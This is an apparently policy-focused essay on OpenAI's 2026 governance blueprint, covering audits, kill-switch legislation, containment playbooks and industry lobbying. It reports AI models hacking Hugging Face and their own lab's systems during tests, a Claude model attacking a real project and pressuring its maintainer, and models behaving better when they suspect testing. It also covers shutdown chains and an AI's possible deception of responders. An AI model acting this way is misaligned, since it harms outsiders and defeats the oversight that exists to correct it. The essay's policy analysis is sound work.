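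Tracing what AI agents do will probably matter more as they send emails, write code and spend money. If an agent empties a company's account, investigators need to know which model acted, on whose instructions and with what permissions. Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* lists "privacy-preserving logs" among the blueprint's tools. The newsletter Data Leverage sees immediate value in tracing AI-generated code but expects major privacy difficulties.

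A complete log of what someone's AI assistant did would be a very intimate record. One solution is for the user or employer to keep the log encrypted and give an outside body only a short digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but the outside body could use it to check whether someone had later changed them. A court could order access to the log after an incident. Legislators would still have to decide how long people must keep these logs, and could reasonably exempt agents that can't spend money or change outside systems.

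### What companies have promised by December 2026

On 2 June, the date on OpenAI's framework, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that companies can choose whether to take part, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that officials have no authority to approve or block a model. Officials may still have considerable influence, since a month later OpenAI was waiting for the White House to decide when it could widely release its most powerful models.

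Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the rules for these reviews. The following month, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Trump in a letter to release them. Secrecy makes sense for test questions about weapons, but not for the timetable or the rules on who takes part. Unless those are public, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every company alike.

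Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company sets up internal controls, has a team check them, hires an independent outsider to assess them and makes a committee of independent board members responsible for getting problems fixed. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models that break into other systems.

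Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the government's AI task force told companies to report incidents. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed.

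| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

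The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. The audits also have no deadline. Level 2 audits take months, so an auditor hired on 31 December could at best complete a level 1 audit by the January board meetings. The last commitment is worded even more weakly. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet.

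The accord is voluntary, and each company chooses its own auditor. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A short bill could make the commitments compulsory, set a minimum level of access for auditors, and require each auditor to send its full report to CAISI and publish a summary. Publication would matter most at first, because a company can hire an auditor by 31 December and keep all the findings private.

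## Preparing for misuse and for models that cannot be recalled

Even good audits will miss some dangerous models, and no American auditor can inspect every developer in the world, so the blueprint also plans for the harm such models could do. In his April 2026 interview with Axios, Altman named the two dangers he considered most urgent. He expected AI to create significant cyber threats within a year, and he called a "world-shaking" cyberattack in 2026 "totally possible". He also said that terrorists using AI to try to create new pathogens was "no longer a theoretical thing", then softened this to say that it would soon stop being theoretical.

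### The cyber warning

The first serious case came in July, within four months of the blueprint, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, says that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full risk, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems during tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

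Altman had mostly been warning about people who misuse AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute wrote on X that in these cases, "The AI itself was the attacker" (quoted by Common Dreams). But there was already good evidence of misuse by people, too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the attempts succeeded.

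Altman was right that companies would soon face significant threats. He said only that a "world-shaking" attack was possible, and none appears to have become public by early December 2026.

AI companies have responded by giving defenders their best hacking models first. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in May that Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, from the public. OpenAI's Trusted Access program lets approved security companies, large platforms and governments use its models to find and fix weaknesses. Lehane calls this period a "defenders window", a phrase he credits to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

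There may be little time to prepare before models that anyone can download match the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Axios reported that by August 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download, had reached frontier-level performance.

A large software company can fix many flaws in a few months, but a small hospital running old software often can't. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems, and most of them will never join a program for approved defenders. They need their suppliers to fix the software and somebody to install the fixes. OpenAI's October paper lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have lasted for decades. Money for repairs would probably help these organizations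 more than access to a better model.

### The biology warning

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group.

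Those percentages represent only four and five people, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and doesn't show how much a later model would help a trained biologist.

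Companies' later judgments are more worrying. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold, for help with known types of chemical or biological weapon. In November Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, for help with novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

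These judgments don't contradict the trial, because a company has to decide on safeguards before anyone can run a long laboratory experiment on its newest model. They suggest that Altman was early on novel pathogens, while AI help with known ones is already a practical concern. No biological attack that relied on AI appears to have been publicly reported.

### Why safer models aren't enough

Altman told Axios that responsible companies could contain the biological risk for now, because they controlled the best models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can scan conversations for misuse, ban users and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But Altman expected very capable open models soon, and concluded that "the companies alone" could not keep people safe.

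Anyone can download an open model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. People can then run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. If the developer discovers a danger and deletes the original, the copies keep working. They also spread quickly. *Beyond the Binary* reports that in July 2025 half of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

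The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers two techniques especially important before a model is released. Developers can choose training data carefully, so that the model never learns some of the most dangerous material, and they can give auditors full access before deciding whether to publish the model. Neither helps if a developer in another country ignores it.

The blueprint proposes a "resilient society", with defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good example, because the supplier checks the order whether the customer got help from ChatGPT, a downloaded model or a textbook. In September Lehane endorsed AB 1864, a California bill that would require DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. A customer could still order from a supplier elsewhere, so Congress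 should make screening mandatory nationwide.

Prevention matters even more in biology than in computing. A software company can often fix a serious flaw within days, whereas even the extraordinarily fast development of the first Covid vaccine took eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to American authorization.

OpenAI is less consistent about open models. Altman gave them as a main reason for resilience, yet Lehane wrote in September that frontier safety policy shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name". Lehane is right that most open models are far from the frontier and that security teams benefit from them. But the case for testing a model before release is strongest when its developer cannot recall it. A rule based on capability could require tests for the few open models near the frontier and exempt the rest.

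### What a containment playbook would contain

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) quotes the blueprint's request for "coordinated playbooks to contain dangerous AI systems" after their release. The blueprint describes three situations:

1. Somebody has released the model's weights.
2. The developer can't or won't restrict access to a dangerous capability.
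3. The system acts on its own and can copy itself.

The passage that Axios (2026) called the document's "most chilling" proposes ordinary emergency planning, in which people decide in advance who will do what and then rehearse it. OpenAI borrows from cybersecurity and public health, where responders often can't eliminate a threat and try to limit the damage instead.

AI researchers had worked on this for several years. *Deployment corrections* (2023) adapts cybersecurity practice to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release, with responses from limits on particular users to a full shutdown. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) examines how China is extending its general four-phase emergency system (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI. The paper suggests that developers announce in advance which test results would count as dangerous and how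 they would respond.

Public health also offers a legal model. American law lets federal officials quarantine people only for diseases on a list that the president sets by executive order, so officials know before an outbreak when they may act. AI has no such list, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

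A playbook would need many people besides the developer. In Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, the response escalates through six steps:

1. The developer or the business using the system monitors it and detects a problem.
2. They or their cloud provider disconnect it and cancel its passwords and accounts.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
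4. The data center's operator shuts down the building's computers.
5. Network companies cut the data center's connections.
6. The utility cuts its electricity.

Companies can take the early steps voluntarily, but each later step involves people who know less about the system and does more damage to other customers. Colgan and colleagues conclude that no federal or state official could lawfully cut a data center's power quickly. Backup generators might keep the data center running anyway, as on-site power did in two recent grid disconnections. Colgan and colleagues think a court order to the operator is more realistic, though it would take time.

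The main example is a company that licenses a frontier model, adapts it and runs it on rented computers. The original developer doesn't control the adapted system, so an order to the developer would achieve nothing. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so officials would have many more places to search.

The comparison with disease is also limited because a virus doesn't mislead doctors. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system might deceive or persuade the people who would otherwise shut it down. A playbook should therefore include ways to reach key people and confirm orders without relying on the affected computers.

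### Who may order a shutdown

OpenAI leaves this question open, and the government later had to improvise an answer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The article summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no legal standard for when to use it.

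Mythos 5, one of the models, later became available again to about 100 approved American institutions. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) cites this as proof that narrower options had existed all along. It proposes letting the developer fix the problem first, then restricting particular functions or users, and reserving a global shutdown for a credible risk of catastrophe. That order is sensible for a faulty product but would be too slow for a system that was already copying itself.

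The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would give the decision to the secretary of homeland security. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) links the bill to the Hugging Face incident. DW explains that the "switch" is a set of technical steps. The secretary could start by slowing a model or limiting its users.

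| Power | Who gives the order | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own halt system | The developer | Models on its own systems | Copies elsewhere |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Foreign access, and in June 2026 all access | Systems whose developer has lost control |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | Models that covered developers control | Copies that other people run |
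| EU AI Act, since August 2026 | European Commission | A general-purpose model's availability in the EU | Copies people have already downloaded |

The bill described in Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* would give developers 15 days to report an incident, such as one that killed ten people, caused $100 million in damage or involved a loss of control. That is far too long for an emergency, because the secretary could hardly order a shutdown in time if the first official notice arrived two weeks after the developer lost control.

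Congress could improve the bill by listing a few events that justify an order, requiring notice of them within hours, and letting the secretary address the order to whoever runs the computers. An emergency order could expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. The bill already lets the company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but that request wouldn't go to an independent court.

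Altman wants the government to decide when to slow AI development. Axios reported in August that he had discussed tools for doing so with the White House and wanted the decisions to go through democratic processes. But OpenAI's June framework would not let the government block a release. The two positions are compatible for a closed model, which officials could order offline later, but such an order would come too late for an open model because released copies cannot be recalled.

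### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The blueprint's playbooks concern systems that have reached the outside world, but the best-known incidents of 2026 began in tests. In one, the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July with internet access on and cyber safeguards off when the model attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

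When the institute repeated the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so their better behavior might not carry over to real use. Evaluators need containment plans of their own, including a way to warn outsiders affected by a test.

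OpenAI responded to its July incident by slowing its own work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content* adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

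Between the pauses, OpenAI described its emergency procedure to two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually aims to build a system that shuts down severe cases without waiting for a person.

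By November a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company had also cut off live internet access for frontier training and set its strongest models to test the containment continually.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. If responders still took 30 minutes to check an alert, an AI agent that acted every ten seconds could take 180 actions before the order and three more before it stopped. Faster detection would help more than a faster switch. Automatic shutdown would save most of that half hour, but false alarms would interrupt harmless work, so it makes the most sense for a short list of severe events.

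The pauses are good evidence that a leading company will make real sacrifices to deal with a danger, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a public emergency, because the company controlled the computers and decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI also declined to give Casar and Matsui the logs of the July incident, so they had to rely on its account. A halt system on OpenAI's computers also couldn't stop a stolen copy of a model.

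### Limits on the government's own use of AI

The blueprint also warns that a government with the power to shut down AI models could misuse them itself. Its list of risks, which the law professor Larry Catá Backer reprints in *Open AI* (2026), includes governments "deploying AI in ways that undermine democratic values". OpenAI asks for legal limits on government use but doesn't name a use that the law should ban.

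An article from the Institute for Law & AI explains why existing limits may weaken. It describes how AI could make a president's powers over emergencies, law enforcement, information and national security more effective, and carry the president's preferences into decisions throughout the executive branch. An unlawful order now has to pass through many officials, who can question, refuse or report it. Software that did their work would remove many of those obstacles.

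Companies have tried to set limits by contract. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Axios said in May had effectively blacklisted it. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement ruled out similar uses. But contractual limits work only while the supplier insists on them and the agency can't find another supplier. An agency could also run an open model with no contract at all, whereas a law would apply whichever model it chose.

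OpenAI has since concentrated on oversight. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, sets out three principles. AI should not replace the judgment of the institutions that decide whether government conduct is lawful, reviewers should be able to trace how AI contributed to a decision, and oversight bodies should use AI themselves. OpenAI promised oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. That would be at most about $70,000 each if shared among the more than 70 federal inspectors general.

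Congress could turn the principle about tracing into a rule requiring agencies to keep the instructions they gave an AI system and any output that influenced a decision about a person. Freedom-of-information law would cover those records, and classified ones would go to inspectors general and congressional committees. A named official should also have to approve any decision to arrest someone, stop their benefits or use force.

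Crews welcomes limits on officials but thinks the blueprint as a whole would expand the federal government's role in AI too far. He considers government misconduct a bigger threat than corporate misconduct. This concern supports putting strict conditions on shutdown orders, which a president could abuse as easily as a power to block releases. But it is a poor reason to have no emergency power, because the June order showed that officials will use a vaguer law if they lack a suitable one.

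### Sharing warnings between countries

The blueprint's last proposal is a network of national AI institutes. The United States, Britain, Japan and other governments already formed such a network in 2024. China, which produced Kimi K3, is not a member.

OpenAI added more detail in June, asking for trusted channels between democratic countries and legal certainty that competing developers may share threat intelligence and lessons from incidents. Companies worry that antitrust law could treat such cooperation as collusion. In 2015, Congress addressed the same worry about sharing information on cyber threats by protecting companies that did so for defense. A similar exemption for AI could exclude information about prices, customers and release dates. OpenAI suggests that the network could, over time, help governments check whether other governments were keeping to agreed safeguards.

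Voluntary sharing is unlikely to last. The Washington security policy think tank CNAS (2025) warned that existing commitments between AI companies and the US government already faced difficulties and would probably become insufficient as openness grew riskier. A company that reports a serious failure may lose customers, and a country that reports one may reveal how advanced its models are.

The International Health Regulations set a stricter rule, requiring a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event could become an international health emergency. Countries don't always comply, but the duty gives others grounds to demand answers. An AI agreement could require similar notice when someone steals a frontier model's weights or a model is running outside its developer's control. The notice would have to identify the model and the danger without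 explaining how to repeat the incident.

China and the United States wouldn't need to trust each other to make such an agreement. In 1971, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and neither had to share a weapon design to do so.

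## Weighing rules proposed by the company they would bind

Under its own proposals, OpenAI would pay some of the new taxes, sell some of the subsidized AI and submit to the audits. It knows far more about advanced models than most legislators do, and it would profit from rules that suit it. A legislator can use the company's advice without relying on its good faith by checking four things:

1. Who gains from the proposal, and who pays?
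2. What does it leave out?
3. What has the company lobbied for when there was a real bill to support or oppose?
4. Would the idea be worth passing if somebody else had proposed it?

The last check should decide whether to pursue an idea at all. Portable benefits, for example, would help workers no matter who proposed them. The other checks are most useful for details such as thresholds, definitions and deadlines, where a company can gain a lot from a few words that hardly anyone reads.

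### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought industries wanted four things from government: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products, and help keeping prices up. Politicians supplied these in return for votes and money. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since it was created in 1938.

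Stigler's explanation was that many people share the costs of such rules while a few receive the benefits. Suppose a rule adds $1 a year to the bills of each of about 130 million American households and gives the $130 million to five companies. No household will hire a lobbyist to save a dollar, but each company could spend millions defending the rule and still profit.

Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 although most of them objected, and employers fought the Wagner Act and lost. But the mechanism he described is a good reason to look closely when an industry asks for regulation.

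A company may also want rules for reasons that have little to do with blocking competitors. One federal law is easier to follow than fifty state laws. A company that wants to be careful may need a rule that makes its competitors careful too. Rules can also win customers' trust. The biggest meatpackers came to accept federal inspection in 1906, partly because foreign buyers distrusted American meat, and they got taxpayers to fund it. Inspection also made meat safer, so a rule that benefits companies can benefit the public too.

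The usual worry about AI regulation is that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, as Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* argues. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion and 10% at a startup with $50 million. At SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue, it would take only 1%.

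In a passage of the blueprint that Gardels quotes, OpenAI says regulation should be used to protect children and national security, "not to entrench incumbents through regulatory capture". But OpenAI doesn't propose a way to prevent capture, and its June framework has no conflict-of-interest rules. As a first step, a legislature could publish any bill text that a company supplies, along with the company's name.

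### How people received the blueprint

Few of the policy specialists who commented thought the ideas were bad. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, calls OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". She thinks this is a reason to make sure others finish the conversation, but not to dismiss the document. She also agrees with OpenAI that governments are behind, because most treat AI as a technology problem when it is changing the structure of the economy.

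Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI policy in 2023 and 2024, credited OpenAI with putting the ideas on paper but said none of them were new. According to her handwritten notes, people had already raised all of them at the Senate's nine forums on AI. She told Goldman that the real gap was between naming solutions and "building real mechanisms to achieve them".

Gardels considers the blueprint more visionary and comprehensive than anything from public policymakers, and blames Congress and the Democratic Party for leaving a vacuum that technology companies have filled. He accepts that readers should suspect self-interest, but points out that a company can still be right, as he thinks Anthropic was in its dispute with the Pentagon. Feliz's account complicates this argument, which is the main one in the blueprint's favor. If she is right, Washington had the ideas years ago and failed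 to act on them, so another list of ideas from a company would add little unless the company also helped get something passed.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made the harshest version of this criticism. He wrote that the proposals were fundamental changes to society that would take enormous political effort, and that publishing them without that effort was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". On this view, a company can look responsible by endorsing reforms too big to pass while nothing binds it. Leicht said a better version would put the AI industry's political money and lobbying skills behind the agenda.

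Later events support his criticism of the economic proposals more than his criticism of the safety ones. By September OpenAI was supporting particular safety bills and asking Congress for mandatory rules, but it doesn't appear to have backed any bill to raise taxes on capital. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists six priorities, including youth safety and energy, and none of the headings is about taxes.

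Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, coined the word "policymercial" for the document. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026), he argues that parts of it are product pitches. For instance, the section on "AI-first entrepreneurs" proposes that workers start companies and let AI handle the overhead, but it mentions no role for state or federal government. He also notes that OpenAI asks for structured public input on how models behave, which the company "could implement tomorrow" on its own.

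In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (Nemitz, 2026), former European Commission official Paul Nemitz points out that OpenAI neither mentions antitrust enforcement nor proposes requiring data centers to disclose their energy and water use. The second omission weakens one of the blueprint's better ideas, that data centers should pay for their own energy, because nobody can check whether they do if the figures are secret. Some of his evidence is about other companies, though. Microsoft and a trade group got the European Union to keep data on individual data centers confidential. His case is stronger on the EU's code of practice for AI models, which he says OpenAI and four larger technology companies helped to weaken.

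Crews, from the opposite political direction, also expects capture. He thinks partnerships, subsidies and standards boards elevate a few dominant firms while startups struggle with the paperwork, and he cites an argument in The Economist that alarm about AI can benefit those firms commercially. Nemitz wants binding law, whereas Crews wants government to stop subsidizing and steering the industry. Crews's argument is strongest against the blueprint's requests for public money. It is weaker against audits that apply only to the largest developers, since those would burden OpenAI and spare the startups he wants to protect.

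### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI liked the proposals on audits and incident reporting, and told Goldman the blueprint was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier, vaguer documents. But he hoped it meant an end to "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". He was referring to attacks by Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates).

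Leading the Future started in August 2025 and planned to work first in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The couple's $25 million is a third of the total and 25 times the cash OpenAI awarded to the 14 projects developing its blueprint.

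The network is hard to follow. It has separate committees for supporting Democrats and Republicans, plus a nonprofit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

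OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published in June, says that the company has never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that its employees may take part in politics in a personal capacity. It also says that OpenAI does not direct Leading the Future and cannot see into its operations. KION reported that Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, told CNN that OpenAI stayed out of such groups because it wanted to keep control of its own political spending.

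Lehane's role is less clear. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer, for its article *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that Lehane "was consulted" when the group was being set up but has no current involvement. The head of Build American AI had said "the corporate funders all have a say" through the two men who run the super PAC. Leading the Future denied this and said those two make every decision.

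Brockman's donations are his own, not OpenAI's, and a company can't stop its president from giving money away. But he helps run the company and has a very large financial interest in it, so his donations are good evidence of which laws at least one of its leaders wants, and weaker evidence of the company's policy.

The super PAC's main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district whose Democratic primary was on 23 June. That month, OpenAI's policy agenda named the RAISE Act as one of three state laws that other states should follow, while the super PAC, partly funded by OpenAI's president, was spending millions to defeat Bores.

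Leading the Future told reporters that it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Bores warned that the attack would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. Public First, a rival network that is partly funded by Anthropic and favors stronger safeguards, then came to his aid.

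Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second even though his side spent more, which makes it hard to credit the attack ads with the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give the super PAC a friendlier candidate.

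Anthropic's money deserves the same scrutiny as Brockman's. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and that the company gave millions to a linked nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Anthropic could also gain from rules that suit a company already known for caution.

### How industry money fared in November

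AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan, most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost.

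A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 42% of it on the Bores race by his count.

These groups' success rates can mislead, because a super PAC can win almost every race by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modeled itself. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

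*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also concludes that the industry's groups struggled to turn money into victories. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, which could pay for about two more campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores. Legislators may fear such a campaign, but the one against Bores didn't produce what its donors wanted.

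### The Encode dispute

Calvin's complaint about OpenAI dates from 2025, when California was debating SB 53 and Encode, a small nonprofit, was campaigning for the bill. Calvin says that OpenAI tried to undermine the bill through intimidation, using its court case with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics. In October 2025 he wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with an OpenAI subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The company had implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode, which Encode denied.

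Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied publicly that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit, and that it was fair to ask who was behind Encode because it had filed a brief supporting Musk's case without fully disclosing its funding. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to align it with other rules. Some people inside the company were uneasy, including Joshua Achiam, who later helped present the blueprint and who wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great".

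Kwon's explanation justifies asking who paid for Encode's brief, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill unrelated to Musk's claims. Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena is expensive for a small organization to answer, and other critics could reasonably conclude that opposing the company might expose them to the same expense.

Whether OpenAI opposed the bill depends partly on what counts as opposition. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had already committed to both, so the proposal would have let it meet California's requirements through those commitments, at least one of which was voluntary. The letter didn't ask the governor to reject the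 bill.

### The bills OpenAI has backed and resisted

OpenAI's record on legislation has changed a good deal since 2024.

| Date | Bill | Main effect | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | California SB 1047 | Audits, safety plans and liability for catastrophic harm | Opposed it; the governor vetoed it |
| August 2025 | California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Asked for federal or EU commitments to count as compliance |
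| April 2026 | Illinois SB 3444 | Protection from lawsuits over catastrophic harm | Backed it |
| June 2026 | SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Transparency and incident reporting | Supported them as a common framework |
| August 2026 | Changes to SB 53 | Stronger safeguards | Asked California to make them |
| September 2026 | Four California bills | Independent assessment, auditor standards, DNA screening and child safety | Backed them; the governor soon signed two |

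Salvaggio offers a sympathetic explanation for the first row. He suggests that OpenAI objected to states regulating frontier AI, or to details of the bill, but not to its general aims. OpenAI's recent support for state laws makes an objection to state regulation less convincing as an explanation. The content of the bills explains the pattern better. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to liability for catastrophes and forced them to hire auditors, and SB 53 as passed does neither.

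OpenAI's advice is also most obviously incomplete on liability. The blueprint leaves the question open, yet within days of publishing it OpenAI was supporting SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced in February. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) explains that developers would be shielded from lawsuits over events such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

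The protection SB 3444 gives companies depends mostly on the word "recklessly". A company is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and ignores it, and negligent if it should have known but was careless. Under the bill, a careless company could publish its reports, miss an obvious danger and owe nothing to the families of a hundred victims. The protection would also undermine private insurance, which Crews would like to rely on more, because a company that can't be sued has little reason to buy a policy. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a competing bill, SB 3261, which would create a system for reporting incidents and make developers liable when a model seriously harms a child.

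OpenAI later called for rules that would demand more of it. In August, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had once resisted, as *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes. It said it wanted to raise the bar "across the industry" (Fortune, 2026). In September, it called for national rules because it was concerned that AI could speed up its own development, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

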